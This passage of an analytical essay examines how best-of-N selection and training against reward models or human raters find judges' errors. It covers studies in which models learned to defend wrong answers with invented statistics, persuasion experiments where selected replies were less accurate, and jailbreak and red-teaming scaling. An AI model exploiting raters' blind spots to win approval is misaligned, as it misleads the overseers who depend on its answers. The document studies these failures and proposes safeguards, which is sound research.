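N* is extremely sensitive to the spread. With means one point apart and σc = 1, N* is about 3,000 if σw is 1.25, but 7 if σw is 1.5. It also does not account for the share of samples that are correct, so it gives a rough scale for the crossover, not the exact best N.

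Yano and colleagues find the same four patterns as Khalaf and colleagues, and they identify what determines each one. Accuracy improves from N = 1 to N = 2 exactly when the judge prefers the correct answer in more than half of random pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. How accuracy changes at large N depends only on the upper tails of the judge's score distributions for correct and wrong answers. Developers commonly test reward models on pairs, but a good result guarantees only that accuracy improves from N = 1 to N = 2.

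Yano and colleagues used six highly ranked reward models as judges of the repeated answers that Brown and colleagues had collected, which cover 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, a combination that leads to a decline in accuracy as N grows. In some settings accuracy leveled off or fell as N grew, while the share of problems with at least one correct answer in the sample kept rising.

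The weak point is the assumption that scores are normally distributed, which the formula for N* needs but the general argument about tails does not. Yano and colleagues report a detailed check of the score distribution for only one combination of problem set and model, where several standard families fitted reasonably well. A distribution that fits most scores well can still be wrong about the top one in 10,000, and those are the scores that matter at large N.

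### What carries over from jailbreaking

An exploit that the model produces once in 10,000 answers will rarely appear among 100 candidates and will probably appear among 10,000, however the judge scores it. If exploits always get the top score, the result is the same as in a search that continues until an answer is accepted, with e in place of p. If e also varies across prompts the way p varies across harmful requests, the average over prompts will follow a power law, for the same reason as before.

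The exponent from jailbreaking doesn't carry over. Even in that special case, it would depend on how many prompts have an e close to zero, which can't be inferred from the spread of p across harmful requests. The shape of the curve also changes when exploits must outscore sound answers to be selected. In jailbreaking, the power law appears only in the average over requests. In the analysis by Yano and colleagues, the chance of picking a wrong answer can fall as slowly as a power law on a single problem, and more slowly still if the scores of correct and wrong answers have the same spread.

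The risk of selecting an exploit also doesn't have to rise with N. In jailbreaking, another try can't undo an earlier success, so the share of broken requests can't fall. But when the highest-scored candidate is selected, an additional sound answer can outscore an exploit that would otherwise have won. When the judge ranks answers, step 4 of the argument, that selection finds a judge's errors at a predictable rate, therefore needs the extra premise that some errors outscore the best sound answers. The judge's average accuracy doesn't show whether they do.

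## Experiments on selection against human judgement

People who compare the same two answers twice often change their preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. They repeated their choice in 17 of the 29 comparisons where they had first called one answer only slightly better, and in about three-quarters of the other 46. A rater who picked the same answer in each pair with 80% probability, independently each time, would also repeat 68% of choices on average (0.8² + 0.2²). Some participants may have changed their minds for good reasons, but there is still a lot of noise in their judgements.

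Clear rules seem to help raters judge consistently. In *Soft Measures for Extracting Causal Collective Intelligence* (2024), raters followed written guidelines to choose the better of two annotations of the causes and effects in a text, and they agreed with themselves 90.5% of the time. Unlike a strictly fixed judge, a human rater can also change over longer periods. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator rated the same images again after six months. Agreement was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.54 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the annotator seemed to have become more critical of errors in how the images represented a community.

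Raters also disagree with each other. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five annotators judged 612 pairs of images on aesthetic qualities. At least four of the five agreed on 65.6% of the pairs when they compared the images directly, but on only 52.7% when their choices were inferred from separate ratings of each image. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked how annotators read pairs of answers. Those who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice were more likely to disagree with other annotators, which suggests that much of the disagreement is over close calls.

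Averaging many ratings won't remove the errors that raters share, and the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues shows roughly how much they share. Ten students judged whether programs were correct. Two students' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other, but the verdicts had a correlation of only 0.49 with the truth. If the students had nothing in common except some ability to recognize a correct program, the correlation between two students' verdicts would be only about 0.49², or 0.24. Most of their agreement must have come from something else, such as their habit of checking a program with two or three simple tests.

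### Training for approval

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary training exploits errors like these. They used the question-answering task described earlier and a programming task in which the students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both starting models had about 7 billion parameters.

For the questions, the researchers trained the model once against a reward model fitted to people's verdicts on the same kind of argument, and once against one fitted to general preferences between chatbot answers. They had too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest available tests, to imitate how the students worked. Raters then judged the model's answers from before and after training on 250 questions per task, without knowing which were which.

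| Training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on the same task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The models' correctness barely changed. In the first row, the raters ended up doing worse than a coin toss.

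Wen and colleagues don't publish how the extra approvals divide between correct and wrong answers, but we can calculate it from these figures. If the share of correct answers stays the same, approving more wrong answers raises both the approval rate and the error rate, while approving more correct answers raises approval and lowers error. In the programming task, approval and error rose by almost exactly the same amount, so practically all of the extra approvals were of wrong programs. With the general reward model, wrong answers accounted for about 8 of the 9 points of extra approval. With the task-specific reward model, approvals of wrong answers rose by about 11 points and approvals of correct answers fell by about 5.

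Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. The raters hadn't become lazier, since they spent slightly longer on programs written after training and used the full three minutes on questions both before and after it. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setting, so the result didn't depend on a few gullible people. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness instead, the models improved, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. The flaws in the training reward therefore seem responsible, rather than training itself.

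The trained models had learned to support wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Their wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test a student wrote, whereas the wrong programs they produced before training typically failed the first test.

The programming result is less surprising than the other two because the researchers built the students' habits into the reward. For the questions, the rewards came from human judgements that nobody had designed to be exploitable, and false acceptances rose by 24 percentage points. This is the best evidence for the first half of step 4, that selection finds raters' errors. But it comes from two small models, each measured only before and after training, so it can't show how the errors grow as selection gets stronger.

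### Submitting many models to a public vote

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It converts the votes into scores with essentially the same formula that developers use to fit reward models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test many variants in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants in the month before it released Llama 4. This is best-of-N selection with whole models as the candidates and the public as the judge.

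Several members of the team work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they used Cohere's models to measure the benefit. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The margins of error were around 20 points or more, so chance could also explain part of the second gap.

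Noise in the verdicts can inflate the winning score even when all the candidates are identical. If the margins are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error of a score is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. This apparent gain would disappear once the winner had received enough new votes.

When the variants really differ, selection also picks the ones that voters like more, and that part of the gain lasts. Singh and colleagues simulated this case but report the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 for twenty in another.

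A variant that wins more votes may simply be better, and these results don't show that voters were wrong, because most of their prompts have no answer key. But some evidence suggests that part of the advantage is specific to the site. When Singh and colleagues raised the proportion of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks the Arena's rankings, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. The model may have learned what Arena voters like, or just become better at the kind of prompt they write.

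### A preference that raters do not have

A reward model can learn a preference that the judge who ranked its training data doesn't share. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a small model to link quality with an irrelevant feature. When a prompt contained a certain common phrase, the model tended to give either a good answer that mentioned AI or a poor one that didn't. GPT-4.1 stood in for human raters and ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the researchers fitted a reward model to those rankings.

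They then used the reward model to choose the best of N answers. The share of chosen answers that mentioned AI rose from 20% at N = 1 to 60% at N = 16. When they instead trained the model to maximize reward, the share reached nearly 100%. Selection also amplified nine other biases they had planted in the same way, including sexism, brand promotion and self-preservation.

People took part only in checking the rankings. They preferred an answer that mentioned AI to one that didn't in 36% of pairs, and the reverse in 1.3%. Their preference was reasonable because the answers that mentioned AI were better. When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time, while the reward model gave the one with it a higher score 77% of the time.

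So the error came from the reward model. Selection made an unwanted feature three times as common with only 16 candidates, but Hahm and colleagues didn't test whether this made people accept more bad answers. They also had to create the link between quality and bias. When the biased and unbiased answers were about equally good, selection did not amplify the bias.

### Choosing the most persuasive reply

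The most direct use of best-of-N on people comes from research on political persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with language models about political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured the shift against a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

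The experiments used a reward model fitted to 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change somebody's mind. At each turn, the language model wrote at least 12 candidate replies (20 in the last experiment), and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. By the formula for best-of-N, choosing from 12 gives a divergence of at most 1.6 nats per reply, or about 11 nats over a conversation of seven turns.

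Selection increased the shift in opinion by 2.3 percentage points on open models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of them, the shift rose from about 6 points to 9. The average gain was only 0.6 points on commercial models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models give more uniform replies, so the reward model has less variation to select from. If they are right, N alone is a poor measure of selection strength, because the effect of N also depends on how much the candidates differ.

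Selection also made the open models less accurate. The share of their factual claims rated as accurate fell by 2.2 points. A language model did most of the fact-checking, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Training on successful past conversations, by contrast, improved accuracy by 4.9 points but had no clear effect on persuasion.

The amount of information in a reply persuaded people, and replies with more claims tended to include more false ones. The evidence is against the idea that selection favoured falsehoods because they persuade. A large Llama model told to use invented information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, false claims didn't predict persuasion once the analysis allowed for the total number of claims.

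The loss of accuracy was larger with other ways of increasing persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. The share of inaccurate claims was 29.7% for the combination and 16.0% for the average condition. Of two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in how OpenAI trained them after the initial stage, one was 3.5 points more persuasive and 12.5 points less accurate than the other. OpenAI hasn't said what it optimized, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of selection on human approval.

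A participant who changes their opinion on a policy may have heard a good argument, so the change does not count as a false acceptance. These experiments therefore measure how far selection can move people's opinions, and the accuracy figures give only indirect evidence of whether it leads them into error.

Later experiments come closer, because they asked people whether they had noticed anything false. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. These are the average shifts in opinion compared with a neutral chat:

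| Persuader | Number of people | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI models | – | about 13 |

The tournament began with 1,154 human persuaders, and roughly the best tenth went on to the main experiment, where they shifted opinions by 2.5 points more than random recruits did. The selected persuaders also had more practice and higher pay, so selection may account for only part of the difference. Persuasiveness varied little within a group, with a standard deviation of around 0.7 points, so even a much larger tournament would probably have gained little.

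The AI models lost their lead over the coached debaters when limited to human writing speed and message length. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without those limits and 12 with them. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

Participants could barely tell when claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. Their feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. This looks like a stable error that many people share, and training that rewards people's sense of having learned something would not discourage false claims.

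The effect also extended to behaviour. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, an AI model raised donations by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence. Five to ten months later, however, the AI models' effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, there was no detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

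Hackenburg and colleagues didn't vary the number of candidates in these experiments. The AI models followed instructions to provide information, the strategy that had worked best in the earlier work. The results show that people have a weakness large enough for selection to exploit, but they don't show how quickly a search would find it.

### Altered images and steered choices

In computer vision, researchers can calculate how to change each pixel of an image so that a network misclassifies it, instead of waiting for random variation to produce an error. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether images altered this way also mislead people. They altered photographs to fool ten networks at once, for example into classifying a cat as a dog, and then showed the images to 38 people for about a fifteenth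 of a second each. They used no human judgements to choose the alterations, so the networks had the same role as a reward model that stands in for human raters.

On two other networks that the search hadn't used, the altered images caused the intended error in 57% to 89% of cases, depending on the type of image. The effect on people was far smaller. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that people made 4 to 9 percentage points more errors than with the same alteration turned upside down. (The paper's first experiment has the same number of participants in every group as the 2018 study, so it is probably the same data.) The upside-down alteration is a good control because it degrades the picture about as much but changed the networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of images.

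Elsayed and colleagues also made people choose between two wrong labels. For example, people might see a picture of an aeroplane, altered so that a network would label it a dog, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the label the alteration was aimed at more than half the time, so the alteration did more than make the picture harder to see.

The effect is small but still measurable when viewing time is unlimited. In three experiments with about 390 people each, Veerabadran and colleagues showed two altered versions of the same photograph and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. People chose the version the networks scored higher for that label about 4 to 6 percentage points more often than chance. The bias grew with the size of the alteration, which ranged from 2 to 16 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

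*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes the claim that people and networks share these errors. It found that agreement between them was weak and varied a lot between people and images. Agreement fell almost to chance when the experimenters controlled for the choice of images and the answers on offer, which had let people make educated guesses from colour and other superficial features. The paired comparisons by Veerabadran and colleagues are less open to this objection, since both versions come from the same photograph and differ only in the alteration. Even so, a search that fools an unfamiliar network most of the time shifts people's choices by only a few percentage points.

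A stand-in trained on people's behaviour may be a better guide to their errors. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan fitted neural networks to people's choices in simple tasks. They then trained an adversary to steer the networks' choices towards a target by controlling what happened in the task, such as which choices earned a reward. They report that the adversary also succeeded with real people in all three tasks, which involved choosing between options, holding back a response, and making a social decision.

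This setup is similar in structure to training against a reward model. The adversary could train on simulated people as often as necessary, and what it learned carried over to real people. However, it controlled the rewards and could react to each choice, so it had more power over its subjects than a model that only writes answers has over a rater.

### The missing measurement

None of these experiments measures how often people accept wrong answers as N grows over several orders of magnitude. The persuasion experiments measured persuasion rather than false acceptance, and their reward model chose from at most 20 replies. Wen and colleagues measured false acceptance, but at only two points. By contrast, steps 1 and 2 of the argument are based on curves that run to 10,000 tries on the same requests.

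A direct copy of the jailbreaking experiment might not be very informative on hard tasks. The raters in the first row of the table above accepted 41% of wrong answers even before the model was trained for approval. If each wrong answer went to a new rater until one accepted it, and the verdicts were independent, 93% would pass within five tries. A long curve would require tasks on which raters rarely make mistakes, which would make the experiment very expensive. Wen and colleagues paid $1.50 to $3 per verdict. At that rate, ten thousand verdicts on each of 159 items would cost between $2.4 million and $4.8 million if no search ended early.

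Measuring the effect of choosing the top-scored answer would be much cheaper, because people only have to judge the winners. A researcher could take questions with known answers, use a reward model to choose the best of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 answers to each, and give the winners to raters who haven't seen the questions. Estimating how often raters accept a wrong answer, to within five percentage points, takes about 400 verdicts on wrong answers at each N, or 2,000 in all. If half of the winners were correct, the researcher would need about 4,000 verdicts, which would cost $12,000 at $3 each, plus the cost of computing.

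## Whether the inference from models to human raters holds

Without such a measurement, the claim that selection finds raters' errors at a predictable rate rests on an analogy with machine judges. There are four reasons to think the analogy exaggerates the danger to human raters, and one to think it understates the danger.

### Few ratings and unlimited queries

No one asks a human rater to judge 10,000 answers to the same question. If a rater wrongly accepts 1 answer in 1,000 and judges ten, the chance of at least one false acceptance is only about 1%. If people were the only judges, the jailbreaking results at large N would therefore hardly matter.

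But a reward model fitted to human ratings can score as many answers as the developer can generate. It then matters how many of the reward model's errors the human raters would also make.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, searched for such errors exhaustively. They had ten public reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question of what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. A token is a word or a fragment of one, and the models' vocabularies contain between about 128,000 and 256,000 of them. They then had the models rank more than 7,000 things, people and concepts from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of items.

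The rank correlation between a reward model and the visitors averaged 0.29, compared with 0.55 between two reward models. This means that a reward model ordered about 65% of pairs the same way as the visitors, and about 78% the same way as another reward model. The models therefore seem to share some errors that people don't make. The visitors ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it 320th on average, and one model ranked "Sports bra" first. The visitors ranked "Black people" around 200th and the models around 6,600th. Christian and colleagues suspect that the low ranking comes from training against harmful answers, since the rejected examples mention minority groups disproportionately often.

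The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the visitors saw pictures and weren't a representative sample, and no developer had fitted these models to the visitors' choices.

Other errors look more human. Most of the models gave higher scores to common words, much as people tend to like what they have often seen. But Christian and colleagues think this preference may come from the language models underlying the reward models, rather than from the raters. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* also found that defaults, recommendations and highlighted options affected the decisions of people and language models in systematically different ways.

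Experiments by Dezfouli and colleagues measured how much of an adversary's effect on a learned model of people carries over to real people. In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a reward. The researchers fitted a neural network to the choices of 484 people and trained an adversary to steer the network towards one square. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't steer choices by rewarding the target square more often. The network chose the target square 76.4% of the time, and 157 new people chose it 70% of the time. No preference would be 50%, so about three-quarters of the effect carried over.

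When the network was fitted to a simple learning algorithm instead of to people, almost all of the adversary's success carried over (73.8% on the copy and 73.4% on the original). How much carries over probably depends on how good the copy is. Much less carried over in the image experiments, where the networks weren't fitted to people's choices in the task. A reward model is fitted to human choices, but it has to cover far more than a game with two squares, so exploits found against it may carry over to people less often than the adversary's did.

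### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that 1 answer in 1,000 fools the rater and 1 in 1,000 exploits the reward model. Suppose also that the reward model gives every exploit the same top score, and that one-tenth of the exploits would fool the rater too.

| What the rater judges | Chance of a false acceptance |
|---|---|
| One unselected answer | 0.1% |
| Ten unselected answers, one at a time | 1.0% |
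| The top-scored of 10,000 answers | 10% |
| The top-scored of 10,000, if the reward model has only the exploits that also fool the rater | 63% |

Ten thousand answers contain about ten exploits, so the winner is almost certainly one of them. The rater recognizes the exploit 90% of the time and wrongly accepts the answer the other 10%. Further queries can't raise that 10%, because it is the share of exploits that also fool the rater. The rater is still a hundred times more likely to wrongly accept this winner than an unselected answer.

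The reward model's errors partly protect the rater, because the winning answer is usually an exploit that fools only the reward model. Suppose the developer notices these absurd winners and corrects nine-tenths of the exploits that fool only the reward model. The chance that the winner is an exploit falls from nearly 100% to 85%, but the chance that the winner fools the rater rises from 10% to 45%. A better reward model can therefore expose raters to more answers that mislead them, unless the developer also corrects the errors that the model and the raters share.

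The example assumes that all exploits score equally. If the reward model scores absurd answers highest, the table overstates the risk to the rater. The one-tenth figure is also invented, and nobody seems to have measured the true share for a reward model in commercial use.

### People who learn from what they see

A language model in a jailbreaking experiment doesn't remember the previous 9,999 attempts, whereas a person would, and would become suspicious and perhaps warn colleagues. If p, the chance that a try succeeds, starts at 1% and halves with each refusal, the total chance of success never exceeds about 2%, however many tries follow. So the objection is right when somebody keeps putting the same request to the same person, and the jailbreaking curve doesn't apply in that case.

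A rater has much less to learn from when a reward model does the selecting. The reward model scores all 10,000 candidates and the rater sees only the winner, so there is no run of failed attempts to make the rater suspicious. The reward model doesn't learn from those attempts either. Its scores stay the same until the developer fits it to new judgements, even if raters get better at judging in the meantime.

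Raters who judge many winners can still notice a trick that recurs across questions. This protects them better against a search that keeps finding the same exploit than against one that finds a different exploit for each question.

A search can also exploit a judge that learns, if the judge changes in a predictable way. In the game with two squares, people adjusted their choices after every reward, and the adversary used those adjustments to steer them toward a target square. It tended to reward the target square when the person was likely to choose it, and it assigned the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that square and see them.

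### Fluent answers instead of misspelled requests

Random capitals and misspellings can get a request past a language model, but they wouldn't make a reader think that a wrong answer was right. Reward models also make some errors that people wouldn't make. When Christian and colleagues used an algorithm to search for longer high-scoring answers, one small reward model gave a very high score to an ungrammatical string ending "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!", which few readers would choose as the best answer to any question.

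In ordinary selection, however, a language model writes the candidates, and nearly all of them are fluent. They differ in content, tone and length, which readers do respond to. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) tries to correct reward models' preferences for several such features, including length, the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold type.

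A fluent generator also rarely produces the gibberish that would fool only the reward model, so a larger share of the exploits it does produce can fool a person, as in the invented example.

A rater can prefer long answers with bold type without making a false acceptance. A long answer may be right, and a reader who likes the formatting may still notice that the conclusion is wrong. These biases show which features selection is likely to amplify, but not whether those features mislead people. The best evidence that they can comes from Wen and colleagues, whose models learned to defend wrong answers more convincingly.

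### Disagreement between raters

Raters often disagree, so an answer that fools one may not fool another. A reward model trained on many raters' judgments should average out their individual mistakes, leaving fewer for selection to exploit.

Averaging ratings reduces only the mistakes that differ between raters. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists common biases that could affect ratings, such as giving too much weight to what comes first or last, tending to agree with statements, and favouring one's own beliefs. It draws the list from psychology and doesn't measure how much raters share these biases. The best available indication that raters share mistakes is still the experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which students' verdicts on programs agreed more than their accuracy could explain.

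Raters with opposite opinions can also share a bias. If each prefers answers that match their own opinions, they will reward opposite answers, but a reward model can still learn to favor agreement with whoever is asking.

A trick can raise an answer's score even if it fools only a minority of raters. Suppose a wrong answer normally beats a right one in 5% of comparisons, but in 30% if it contains a certain trick. The usual formula for fitting reward models then puts the wrong answer 2.9 points below the right one without the trick and 0.8 points below with it. A right answer still wins if the candidates include one. But on a hard question where every candidate is wrong, the 2.1 points the trick adds will often decide the winner.

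*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) tested what happens when most of the feedback shares an error. For each question, the training data contained three biased responses and one unbiased response. Standard reward models learned to predict the bias, and their accuracy was about 1.7% on one dataset and 9% to 10% on the other. A version that adjusted how heavily it relied on the feedback for each question reached 67.6% and 49.2%. The standard method therefore passes on nearly all of a shared error when three-quarters of the data contain it, but adjusting the reliance on feedback can reduce how much reaches the reward model.

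### Generators that search better than chance

The objections so far suggest that there will be fewer errors than the jailbreaking curve implies. But that curve comes from random changes to the form of a request, which is a very weak search. A capable language model might propose exploits far more often than random changes produce them.

If the generator proposes exploits ten times as often on every question, and exploits are still rare, then 1,000 candidates have the same effect as 10,000 did before. The average curve shifts, but its exponent stays the same. If the generator can also find exploits easily on the questions that used to be hardest, the curve's shape can change too, as Halder and colleagues argue it did under strong attacks.

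Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured how success depends on the capability of both sides. They tested more than 600 pairs of language models, with one model attacking and the other as the target. Each attacker had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests. Capability was the model's score on MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test covering many subjects, and the gap was the difference between the two scores after conversion to log-odds. (A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a score of 73% has log-odds of about 1.)

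For most targets, the success rate followed an S-shaped curve as the gap changed. The median curve was

log-odds of success = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

This gives a success rate of 31% when the two models are equally capable, 72% when the attacker is one unit ahead, and 7% when it is one unit behind.

If raters behaved like these targets, they would become much easier to mislead as generators overtook them. That direction is plausible, since it is hard to check work that one couldn't have done oneself. But the numbers can't be carried over to people, because all 29 targets were language models. When Panfilov and colleagues apply their curve to people, they treat the person as the attacker and forecast that human testers will become less effective against more capable models. A rater would be the target, and the study didn't test people in that role. An exam score may also be a poor guide to how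 easily somebody accepts a wrong answer.

Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores would predict, probably because of how their developer trained them. A judge's preparation for the task can therefore matter more than its general ability, and the same may be true of people.

A more capable generator also gets better at writing sound answers, which may outscore its exploits when the highest-scoring answer is selected. Capability alone therefore doesn't determine how often selection misleads a rater. But if that rate changes with every new generator, a developer can't measure it once and assume it will hold for the next. This is a serious problem for the second half of step 4, even if the rate is regular for any one combination of generator, reward model and raters.

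### Whether to optimize for a grader at all

Before anyone had measured these curves, alignment researchers were already debating what would happen if a very capable system optimized for human ratings.

One side argued that strong enough optimization was almost certain to break human judgement. People's ability to tell good arguments from bad developed in response to persuasion by other people. A system whose answers get higher ratings than any person's is searching harder for approval than human persuaders do, so it will find arguments that human judgement never had to withstand. Similarly, early web search engines could identify a page's subject reasonably well by counting how often it mentioned a word, until people began writing pages to rank highly.

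The argument is persuasive about the limit but doesn't estimate when judgement would start to fail. It also depends on the judge's errors being especially large among the highest-rated answers, which may not be true of every task. A search has much less to exploit when a person checks a mathematical proof one short step at a time than when a person judges a long political argument.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, agrees that a strong search will fool a grader, but says developers don't have to build agents that search this way. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". He gives the example of a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. One child comes to value hard work, while another wants only to do whatever his mother would rate most highly. At first they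 behave alike. As the second child gets cleverer, he finds ways to raise the rating that have nothing to do with work, but the first child has no reason to look for them.

Turner accepts that choosing between options always favours overrated ones. But a person choosing between three projects will rarely make a disastrous mistake for this reason, whereas an agent that searches every possible plan for the highest rating will find the grader's worst errors.

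Critics replied that he hadn't explained how to produce the first child. They also pointed out that people who sincerely want the truth still talk themselves into false and sometimes dangerous beliefs, so an agent can find errors in its own judgement without trying to.

Turner's argument is about what an agent aims at, but best-of-N doesn't depend on the model's aims because the selection takes place outside the model. Even a model that doesn't aim for high ratings will occasionally write an answer that exploits the reward model, and picking the highest-scoring answer from enough samples will select it.

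His argument matters more for how often the generator proposes exploits. The attackers that Panfilov and colleagues tested were told to break their targets. An equally capable model without that aim might propose exploits far less often, so p could stay low even as generators improve. But training on ratings may undo this advantage. The models that Wen and colleagues trained became better at misleading people even though nobody told them to.

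## What the evidence implies for limits on selection

A developer often doesn't know how many of a generator's answers exploit the judge, especially after training has changed the generator. But the developer sets the number of candidates the judge chooses from, and that number limits how much more likely selection can make any kind of answer.

### The factor-of-N bound

Let e be the chance that one unselected answer is of some particular kind, for example that it contains a dangerous error. The selected answer can be of that kind only if at least one of the N candidates is, and the chance of that is at most the sum of N separate chances:

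P(the selected answer is of that kind) ≤ N × e.

The bound holds for any judge, however noisy or biased, and for a search that stops at the first accepted candidate and gives up after N tries. If e is 1 in 10,000, best-of-100 returns such an answer at most 1% of the time. If exploits always get the top score, the rate is very close to that limit.

The bound is useless for common mistakes, because if a model gets one answer in five wrong, N × e reaches 100% at N = 5. The bound also covers only a single selection. In a conversation like those in the persuasion experiments, choosing from 12 replies at each of seven turns can make a particular sequence of replies up to 12⁷ (about 36 million) times as likely.

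A limit on KL divergence gives no comparable protection. Suppose e is 1 in 100,000 and the developer will tolerate exploits in 1 answer in 1,000. Best-of-100 meets that standard with a divergence of 3.6 nats. A trained model can reach the same rate of exploits with a divergence of only 0.0036 nats, if nothing else about it changes. KL divergence is an average over answers, so even a hundredfold increase in the frequency of a very rare answer barely affects it. A KL limit strict enough to keep exploits below 1 in 1,000 would permit almost no training.

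### Quantilizers

In best-of-N, drawing more candidates makes selection stronger. Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) separates the number of candidates from the strength of selection. A quantilizer ranks outputs by score and draws one at random from the top fraction q. Outputs in that fraction become 1/q times as likely as they were without selection, and the rest are never chosen. For any measure of harm that is never negative, the expected harm therefore rises by a factor of at most 1/q, even if nobody has identified the harm. Taylor proved that no other method with this guarantee achieves a higher expected score.

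A developer can approximate a quantilizer by drawing 10,000 answers and picking one at random from the 100 that score highest. If 1 answer in 10,000 is an exploit that always gets the top score, best-of-10,000 returns an exploit 63% of the time and the quantilizer does so 1% of the time. Drawing a million answers and picking one at random from the top 10,000 would still return an exploit 1% of the time.

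The quantilizer gives worse answers than best-of-10,000 when the judge is right. With a perfect judge and normally distributed quality, its answer averages 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.85 for best-of-10,000. Best-of-100 has the same worst-case factor of 100 as the quantilizer and averages 2.5, so the quantilizer does only slightly better and needs far more samples.

Both methods multiply the generator's own rate of exploits, e. If training has made exploits ten times as common, the same cap permits ten times as many. The developer therefore needs an estimate of e to choose N or q.

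### How large an audit a cap requires

Suppose again that the developer will tolerate exploits in 1 selected answer in 1,000 and wants to use N = 100. By the bound, e must be below 1 in 100,000. If an audit of n answers finds no exploits, e is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so the developer needs to audit about 300,000 answers and find none. A clean audit of 3,000 answers shows that e is below about 1 in 1,000, which is enough only for N = 1, meaning no selection.

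Wen and colleagues paid $1.50 to $3 per verdict. At that rate, 300,000 verdicts would cost $450,000 to $900,000. N = 1,000 would require ten times as many verdicts.

Auditing only the winners is much cheaper. The developer can run best-of-100 on 3,000 prompts and have people check the 3,000 selected answers, at a cost of $4,500 to $9,000 in verdicts. If none is an exploit, the rate among winners is below 1 in 1,000. However, this result applies only to the generator, judge and N tested, whereas the larger audit supports the bound for any judge. The rate may be higher even at a smaller N. In the earlier example where a few sound answers outscored the exploits, exploits won 0.003% of the time at N = 10,000 but 3.5% at N = 1,000.

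Either audit bounds only the average exploit rate, e, across prompts. That average could be 1 in 100,000 even if 1% of answers were exploits on one prompt in every 1,000. On such a prompt, best-of-100 could return an exploit 63% of the time.

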